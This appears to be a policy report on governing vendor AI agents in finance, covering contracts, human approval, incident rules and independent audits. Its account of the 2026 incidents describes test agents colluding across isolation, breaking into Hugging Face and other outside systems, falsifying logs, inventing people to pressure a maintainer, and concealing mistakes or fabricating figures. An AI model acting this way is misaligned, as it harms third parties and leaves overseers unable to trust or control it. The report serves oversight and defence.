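In 2023, US bank regulators reminded banks that using a third party doesn't reduce their responsibility for the work. A bank that uses a vendor's model must either use the contract to get the evidence it needs or restrict the system until the missing evidence matters less.

| What the contract should provide | What the bank does with it | What the bank can do without it |
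|---|---|---|
| Attack test reports with raw counts, for the product as sold | Sets limits on what the agent may do | Runs its own attacks and assumes that some injections will succeed |
| Notice before the model, its safeguards or its fallback changes | Repeats its tests before the change takes effect | Fixes the model version where possible, and runs the same short test every day to detect changes |
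| Notice of incidents within a set number of hours | Suspends the agent and searches its logs | Keeps its own record of every request, answer and payment |
| Rights to audit, or to send an auditor | Checks the vendor's account of its own work | Relies on outside certificates and keeps the system away from payments |

The notice of changes should cover fallback models as well as new versions, since Claude Fable 5.1 passed some requests to an older model.

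Since 2022, American companies that provide certain services to banks have had to alert them to computer-security incidents that disrupt those services for four hours or more. An injection attack that redirects payments doesn't disrupt the service, because the agent keeps working. The contract should therefore require notice of any successful manipulation of the product, even if it happened at another customer.

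Developers generally supply a standard package of published test results, outside auditors' reports on the company's general security, and notice before a model is retired (at least 60 days for Anthropic's publicly released models). Some of this is useful, but none of it describes the bank's own agent. Many banks instead rent models through large cloud companies, which have sold to banks for years and offer contract terms on audits and regulators' access. However, an audit of a cloud company's data centre provides little information about how another firm trained the model running there.

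A small bank can rarely negotiate any of this. It may buy its AI as a feature of the software that runs its accounts, and so have no contract with the model's developer. In their 2023 guidance, the regulators suggest that banks with little bargaining power negotiate as a group, look for another supplier or do the work themselves. Negotiating as a group seems the most realistic option for AI. Fifty community banks that use the same accounting software could pay for one set of adaptive attack tests on the software's AI agent and share the report. Each bank would then need to test only its own permissions and limits.

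Examiners are supposed to take a small bank's size into account. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC may take enforcement action against a large bank for practices it would not pursue at a community bank. This spares small banks some paperwork but does not deter thieves, who may prefer a target with weaker evidence of security. A bank that can't get test reports should let the agent prepare wires but have staff send them.

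Banks also complain that their competitors face fewer demands. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, wants the guidance on models and third parties to cover non-bank financial companies too. CBA (2025) argues that this could build public trust in AI, as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act did for electronic payments. The comparison favours something stronger than guidance, because that 1978 law is binding and limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days.

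### What European law requires in the contract

In the European Union, many of the terms in the table are compulsory. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to include a rented model in most cases, although the act doesn't single out AI.

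Every contract for such a service must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also contain these terms:

- The supplier reports any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service.
- The bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers.
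- The supplier takes part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which hired attackers imitate real criminals against live systems. Regulators require these tests of the more important firms, normally every three years.
- The bank has a way out, with a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

DORA follows the same logic as the OCC's principle. Sending wires would normally count as a critical or important function, while drafting internal memos usually would not. But a European bank breaks the law if it signs a contract for the wire agent without these terms, whereas an American bank that does so has only made a choice that an examiner may question.

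These contract duties fall on the bank, so a developer that refuses an audit clause doesn't itself break the law. But every bank in the EU needs the same clause, so a developer that refuses it gives up the whole EU banking market, which strengthens even a small bank's bargaining position. European authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly and can fine them up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day they fail to cooperate, for a maximum of six months. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.

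DORA gives a bank the right to obtain evidence from its supplier but doesn't specify which evidence to request. A compliance department could obtain every required contract clause and inspect the supplier's buildings without ever requesting an attack success rate. The bank's exit plan for a model also needs to name a second supplier and provide for repeating the bank's attack tests on the replacement before letting it send money.

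### Card data and human approval

The card industry also enforces its security rules through contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies, writes the standard that shops, banks and payment processors must meet if they handle card data. In October 2026 the council added guidance on AI. The guidance is advisory, and the existing requirements take precedence over it (Pogorelec, 2026, *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*).

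The council recommends that companies define an AI system's purpose, permissions and data access before they choose a product. It also advises them to give each system only the capabilities its task needs, enforce those limits with independent controls, and attack the safeguards before extensively testing the system's ordinary functions. This order is sensible because a team that has spent months perfecting an agent will be reluctant to accept that its restrictions don't work.

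The guidance also advises against combining sensitive data, external communication and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one system. EchoLeak depended on that combination. If a job needs all three, the council suggests dividing it among agents with different permissions. This works only if the agent that can send data treats messages from the others as untrusted.

If an agent can see unencrypted card data, the council calls for explicit human approval of any action involving that data. Suppose a travel company's agent rebooks 500 cancelled flights a day and charges the fare difference to customers' cards. If the agent sees the card numbers, a person has to approve 500 actions a day. The company can avoid this by giving the agent tokens, substitute numbers that only the payment processor can match to a card. The agent then has no card numbers to leak. But it could still charge the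 wrong customer, so the company also needs a spending limit.

Elsewhere, the council accepts monitored autonomy, in which an agent performs permitted actions without separate approval. The company has to define those actions, the events that trigger a shutdown and how to reverse changes. The OCC similarly distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output or action before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene in practice.

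A supervisor's practical ability to stop an agent depends on speed. If the agent sends 40 payments a minute and the supervisor needs three minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have sent 120 payments by then. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound while it keeps working. An automatic limit on payments per minute would take effect sooner than any supervisor could act.

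### How much an approval is worth

Having a person approve each action beforehand avoids the problem of speed, but people become careless when they approve many harmless requests. Little published evidence comes from banks, so estimates of the size of this effect have to rely on evidence from other settings.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety warnings. Many of these overrides were correct because the warnings didn't matter for the patient, but a doctor who rightly dismisses nine warnings is likely to read the tenth less carefully. Similarly, Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the requests were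 presumably harmless.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A payment request contains fewer distractions than those pictures, but fraudulent requests are probably rarer than one in a hundred, and fraudsters try to make them look normal.

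If a reviewer at the bank missed 30 per cent of fraudulent wires, a thief who sent five would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt was independent. Requiring the reviewer's approval would still prevent most of the loss, but it would be a poor reason to raise the limit on a single wire from $10,000 to $1 million.

Reviewers also need enough time. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 wires a day would take almost 17 hours of work, or more than two full-time employees. If a bank assigns one person to the job, many wires will get only a few seconds each. The bank would do better to let small payments to established payees go through automatically under a daily cap, and send the reviewer only payments that involve a new payee, a changed account number or an unusually large sum. For those, the reviewer should call the customer on a number already on file, because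 a thief who controls the customer's mailbox can answer any email.

A bank can measure how well its reviewers catch fake wire requests by planting some among the real ones, blocked from paying out. Suppose it plants 60 in a month and the reviewers reject 42. Their true detection rate is probably between 57 and 80 per cent, and the bank should use the lower figure to set its daily cap. An examiner could learn more from that result than from a policy stating that a human approves every wire.

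## The agent break-ins of summer 2026 and the incident rules that followed

The attackers described so far have been people with something to gain, such as the applicant who hides text in a CV or the thief who controls a customer's mailbox. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into an outside company, even though nobody had told them to attack it.

### What the agents did

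The agents were OpenAI's and the company was Hugging Face. Around 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could see their full abilities. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness offered no way in.

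METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

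OpenAI says the agents accessed limited private data at Hugging Face (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their proof, so they looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. METR found false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Step 5 of the invoice agent's assurance case relies on logs that the agent can't alter, and after July a deployer has good reason to test whether the agent can alter them.

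Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge inside simulated networks, across 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet, a total of 19 times. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

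Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these figures can't be treated as failure rates for the two models. A mistake in the task also led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents with the correct instructions sometimes behaved in the same way.

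OpenAI (2026) describes a third case, at Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Irregular's testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some models took offensive action in the real world during a few tests.

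Stronger isolation would have helped at OpenAI and Irregular, but not at AISI, which had given its agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would.

### Why failures in testing matter to deployers

Hugging Face, the maintainer and the website's owner had neither bought an AI product nor agreed to take part in a test. A deployer can become a victim in the same way. It can also be harmed indirectly, because many firms that build AI products download models and data from Hugging Face.

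Customers also use the same models, although usually in a different configuration. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But a filter that blocks hacking doesn't stop an agent from looking for unintended ways to finish a task. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is on general sale, attacked the software supply chain without authorisation in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

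Less dramatic behaviour may be more relevant to an office. Fried and Sabin list six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. Models concealed mistakes, searched public code for exposed access keys, and made up earnings figures when they couldn't find the real ones. Some uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. If the wholesaler's agent did that with an invoice it couldn't read, it would publish a supplier's bank details without any attacker's involvement.

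The wholesaler's original claim was about an outsider who sends email, so it wouldn't cover this. The payment service would still enforce the €2,000 limit, but the first step of the case, that the agent has no other route to the bank, is weaker. Given the summer's break-ins, the wholesaler should want both a person and a persistent agent to look for such a route in a copy of the system with no connection to real accounts.

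### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running models.

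OpenAI defined the period under investigation. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR states at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR for this, but a false statement would damage METR's reputation.

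METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. It says this concern affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and said that if companies won't grant that, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

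The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower first investigations that give the public the basic facts sooner. METR's August report, which is roughly one of these, is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but customers can't use it to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

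### Pauses, deadlines and a lawsuit

AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports a second, broader pause in training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 29 September, when this pause was nearly over, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a training pause. Outsiders could not confirm that training had stopped.

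OpenAI also set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. According to Fried and Sabin, it will report a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, because early details could expose an unrepaired weakness in the victim's systems, though OpenAI may issue a short notice first. The deadlines are hard to check. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, and OpenAI published it eleven months later. To judge whether OpenAI is meeting its deadlines, readers would need to know when each incident happened, when somebody noticed it and when staff classified it.

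On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. How much OpenAI's staff knew before July will probably matter, because some of the incidents the company disclosed in September were older than the attack. However, people can know that agents cheat without expecting them to attack third parties. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, yet a week later it was surprised by how severe its own agents' behaviour was.

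A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and can question its staff under oath, which METR could not do. The process may take years, though, and a company that expects its incident reports to become evidence against it may write fewer of them.

### The ten practices

In October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published voluntary advice for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the advice is meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

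The agencies define a new kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Unlike a cyberattack, which targets a computer system or its data, a control incident is caused by the AI system.

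Under this definition, EchoLeak was not a control incident, because Copilot followed an attacker's instructions. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. AISI's case is less clear, because the agents were allowed to use the internet and nobody had told them what they could not do there. But the definition includes implicit policies, and a rule against deceiving strangers is easy to infer.

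The difference affects what a deployer does next. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay an unlisted account. If the log shows that it had read hidden text, the wholesaler should look for similar emails and ask the builder to repeat the injection tests. If the agent had read nothing unusual, the developer needs to know, because its model may be doing the same for other customers. When one agent follows another's message, as many did in July, the definition doesn't settle whether the agent that sent the message counts as an attacker.

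The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The payment service's refusal of that unlisted account could be one, and it may be the only warning the wholesaler gets, even though the wholesaler loses nothing.

The ten practices cover five stages. The examples in the last column apply the practices to the invoice agent and do not come from the agencies.

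| Stage | Practices | Evidence the wholesaler could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | The agent's permissions and allowed network addresses; a timed test of the stop switch |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors | Alerts on refused payments; a staged violation that should set off an alert |
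| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. limiting and shutting down the activity | Logs stored where the agent can't reach them; a record of who stopped it and when |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | A test that reproduces the failure and now passes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. informing the public | Dated notices to suppliers, the bank, the developer and the authorities |

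Much of the advice on preparation matches the summer's failures. The agencies want operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels and to send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible only to a short list of approved addresses. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to tell agents clearly what their task includes. AISI had not made clear to its agents whether their task included internet use.

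Clear instructions are easy to write, but they are weak protection by themselves. Irregular's models had been wrongly told that they were offline. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and tests of emergency shutdown procedures.

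All ten American practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but some suit deployers better than others. The wholesaler can limit permissions, rehearse a shutdown and give outsiders an address for reporting problems, but it can't prevent an agent from copying a model's weights, because only the developer or the hosting company holds them. The Australian guidance doesn't cover agents in ordinary use. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

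### What harmed outsiders can expect

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The list partly supports this view. Only the eighth practice is mainly about affected parties, although the second also advises operators to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. All ten are voluntary, so a victim whom nobody contacts has no right to invoke them.

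Suppose the wholesaler's agent can't find an invoice and logs in to a supplier's website with a password it found in an old email. The supplier notices the strange login and needs to know whose agent it was, what the agent opened or changed, whether the password still works, and whom to call. It may also have to inform its customers by a legal deadline. The wholesaler and its software firm have most of the answers, but the supplier has no contract with the software firm.

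The agencies could fairly reply that they were writing a manual for operators, that compulsory notice and compensation need a statute, and that good containment protects outsiders better than any notice does. But this doesn't help the supplier in the meantime. A short law could require operators to give each affected party those facts within a fixed number of days, without waiting for agreement on how to prevent such incidents.

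Who was notified that summer, and when, depended on who was involved. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised it was responsible. AISI told the code-hosting platform GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. But according to OpenAI, AISI did not tell it about GPT-5.6 Sol's part until 3 August, six days after the alert.

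Deployers can also prepare to be the victim of a break-in. SANS, a security training organisation, has published a self-check that companies can use to see whether their incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including what to request from the vendor. They can also use it to check whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. To prove it, a company needs hashes of the files from before the break-in, stored somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

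### What developers and testers now promise to document

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on an advanced model. The aim is for this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, which is related to the security assurance case but predates it. OpenAI calls this an aspirational "north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

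*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* summarises OpenAI's training safety guidelines, which go well beyond security. The written case for a training run should cover how training discourages cheating and how the company contains and monitors the model. Staff should find and repair training tasks that reward a model for cheating. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, publish its findings after a serious incident and tell affected third parties as soon as possible.

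The dissent report is probably the most useful of these ideas for other companies. It takes few resources and requires somebody to look for attacks that the builders overlooked. The veto is harder to assess. According to IT之家, the leaders responsible for a run should be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. But the same people may be under pressure to finish the model, and outsiders won't know how often anyone has used the veto.

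OpenAI's November framework describes controls that the company says are already working. It has three stages (research, staff use and public release), with a review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

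That figure is precise enough to test, but it measures only the last part of the delay. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and their operators stopped them an hour after an alert arrived. In both cases, most of the time passed before anyone knew the agents were misbehaving. The time monitors take to notice a staged violation would be a more informative figure.

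OpenAI also has its strongest models continually search for weaknesses in the containment. This is sensible as long as OpenAI follows the American agencies' advice to use AI for such attacks only where an agent that exceeds its task can't harm critical systems.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports on three changes the institute had promised in August. AISI has tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute has completed a first phase of this work and resumed most of its testing.

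| Document | What an outsider can check | What would show the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Whether findings appear after an incident that the public knows about; affected companies can say when OpenAI told them | Dated safety cases and dissent reports, open to an auditor, with a count of vetoes |
| OpenAI's November framework | Very little beyond its wording | An unannounced halt, timed by a visitor; an attempt to reach the internet from a training machine |
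| AISI's account of its changes | GitHub can confirm what AISI told it and what remained on its platform | An outside review in which testers stage a forbidden action and see whether the new monitors stop it |

OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case, but OpenAI sets the guidelines itself and can change them. AISI, which usually scrutinizes others, said in August that it intended to have METR review its own incident.

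OpenAI and AISI have also chosen different limits on internet access. A complete block is easier to verify, because an inspector can confirm fairly quickly that a training cluster has no connection to the internet. But Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and others think some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments during testing, because an isolated test may not show what a model would do in a real attack. If they are right, testers will have to keep some connections open, and an inspector will have to try to misuse each one.

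## Independent auditors and government testers

Few outsiders have a legal right to examine an AI company, so most inspectors need the developer's agreement before they can try to misuse its network connections. The agreement determines what they can see and what they may publish.

These examinations take four main forms. Government institutes test models, often before release. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months with some of the access employees have. Private auditors check a vendor's product or procedures and issue a certificate. Some American states make developers publish safety information that officials can question, and California is also working on a register of auditors.

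| Arrangement | Who checks | What they may see | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | AISI in Britain, CAISSI in the United States | Models, often before release, and some safeguards | Taxpayers | Reports on some of the models |
| Embedded assessment | An evaluator such as METR | Internal data and staff, within agreed limits | Donors, in METR's case; the company supplies free use of its models | A report, after the company's redactions |
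| Private certificate | An auditor whom the vendor chooses | Policies, records and sometimes test results | The vendor | A certificate or an entry in a register |
| State scheme | The developer first, then state officials | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The developer for its own compliance, taxpayers for the officials | The frameworks, minus trade secrets |

A private certificate comes closest to what the wholesaler needs, because it can cover the invoice agent as sold. None of the four would normally cover the wholesaler's own permissions, supplier list or payment cap.

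### Testing by agreement

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, wrote the attacks that raised the hijacking rate of one Claude model from 11 to 81 per cent. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research, access and staff.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British AI Security Institute described how it divides its testing effort. Automated tests come first and take a week or two, including quality checks. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand and devising new attacks. A large jump in ability calls for outside experts and sometimes for studies of how much the model helps a human attacker, which can take several weeks. The institute called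 this process an ideal it had not yet reached, and admitted that the quick tests may wrongly clear a model that the slower ones would have caught.

That was in 2024, when the institute also thought the science was too young for its results to certify a system as safe. The tests focus on dangers to the public, such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so a deployer can't take a good result as evidence that an office agent resists hidden instructions. The exception is the institute's work on safeguards, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public.

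They also explain that the arrangement is fragile. The institute can't compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, according to a Politico report they cite, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. A thorough test takes several weeks, so a delay that long could use up much of the time before a release.

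American reviews have a different weakness. A federal order in mid-2026 dealt with government reviews of new models, and by July companies and policy groups were complaining that they couldn't tell how the process worked. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Customers learn very little from a model's passing a review if nobody outside the agency knows what it tested or what would have failed.

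Testers can examine models with downloadable weights without anybody's consent, but they need permission to examine the most capable models, which are closed. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and found it less skilled at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### Deeper access, and what can leak

A tester with an ordinary account sees only requests and answers, which would not have been enough to discover that Claude Fable 5.1 was passing many requests to an older model. Someone with the routing logs could have found this in minutes. Training records would show whether a developer had trained its model on the same kind of attack that it later reported the model had resisted.

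Ordinary customers have no access to some systems, such as the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking that software and found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring and also found several new vulnerabilities. Both companies had built their monitors with care but needed outsiders to find these flaws.

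Every evaluator with access is another place secrets can leak from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves took one of METR's access keys and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in model credits. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the thieves had reached sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious.

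An evaluator's error can also give a model access to systems outside the test. Irregular's configuration error, which connected a test to the internet, affected Meta too. Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability at another company during an evaluation, according to a Meta statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). A developer that gives its model to outside testers therefore has to examine their security as well as its own.

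METR, for example, sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted. In its most sensitive work, only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output (METR, 2026). They call the model by an animal codename, even in conversations where everybody knows which company made it, and keep a separate secret copy of their software for each evaluation. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns staff against betting on prediction markets about matters a colleague may have inside knowledge about.

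One drawback of these rules is that customers can't get a candid opinion from the people who know most about a developer's security. Under METR's policy, for example, staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information except in official publications.

Developers and auditors have several ways to reduce the risk of a leak, and each gives something up.

In an **on-site review**, evaluators work at the company on its machines, so the files never leave. Anthropic has given six METR employees desks and equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a company can record what the evaluators open and so learn what they are investigating.

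In a **secure room**, an auditor reads the material and takes out only what the company has cleared. This works for a training record or an incident file, but it is a clumsy way to run thousands of attacks, because they need computing power and repeated changes to the test.

Under staged access, the whole team reads policies and organisation charts, a smaller group reads incident records, and perhaps two people see code and logs. The final judgement then rests on those two people, whose work their colleagues can't fully check. Access can also expire after a set time or be limited to a fixed number of queries a day.

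**Summaries by AI.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. In August, METR found that AI agents often misread the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, which is a reason for caution.

A company can also set up an internal audit team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports directly to the board, so it doesn't depend on the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. The auditors can be employees, staff from an outside firm, or a mixture of both led by an internal chief audit executive. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture for its flexibility, since employees can handle the most sensitive material while outside specialists examine the rest.

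Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because new attacks keep appearing. Evidence about access controls and logging lasts longer, and evidence about who can stop a release lasts longest. An internal team is therefore well suited to checks that outsiders seldom have time for, such as whether the list of people who can copy a model's weights is correct this month. Customers would still have to take the company's word for the result, because the team reports to the board and not to them.

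### What survives redaction: METR at Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside examination of a developer so far, at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but the terms would be much the same for an examination of security.

METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work. It had around fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to unreleased models.

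METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its best estimate, based on an index that combines many test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

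According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for that judgement. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up its competitors.

Readers can't recalculate the 1.9 or judge whether METR chose the right data, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty, as they would with expert testimony. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore at least know where the gaps are, information that most certificates don't include.

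It also helps to ask which findings the company would have liked to remove. A company about to sell shares has little reason to hide rapid progress, so "twice as fast" is not one of them. METR's comparison of two versions of an Anthropic report is more telling. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

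The difference between 1.97 and 2 is numerically trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from the public report alone. The strongest argument for embedded assessment is that even a heavily redacted report from an assessor can show the public that a company's private evidence was less reassuring than its published summary.

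Redaction does more damage when customers need the details. If METR had found that hidden instructions succeeded against one product in 12 per cent of attacks, and the company had removed the success rate and the product's name, a deployer couldn't use the redacted report to set a payment limit. Developers could send such findings to affected customers in confidence, as they already do with other audit reports.

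### Four levels of assurance

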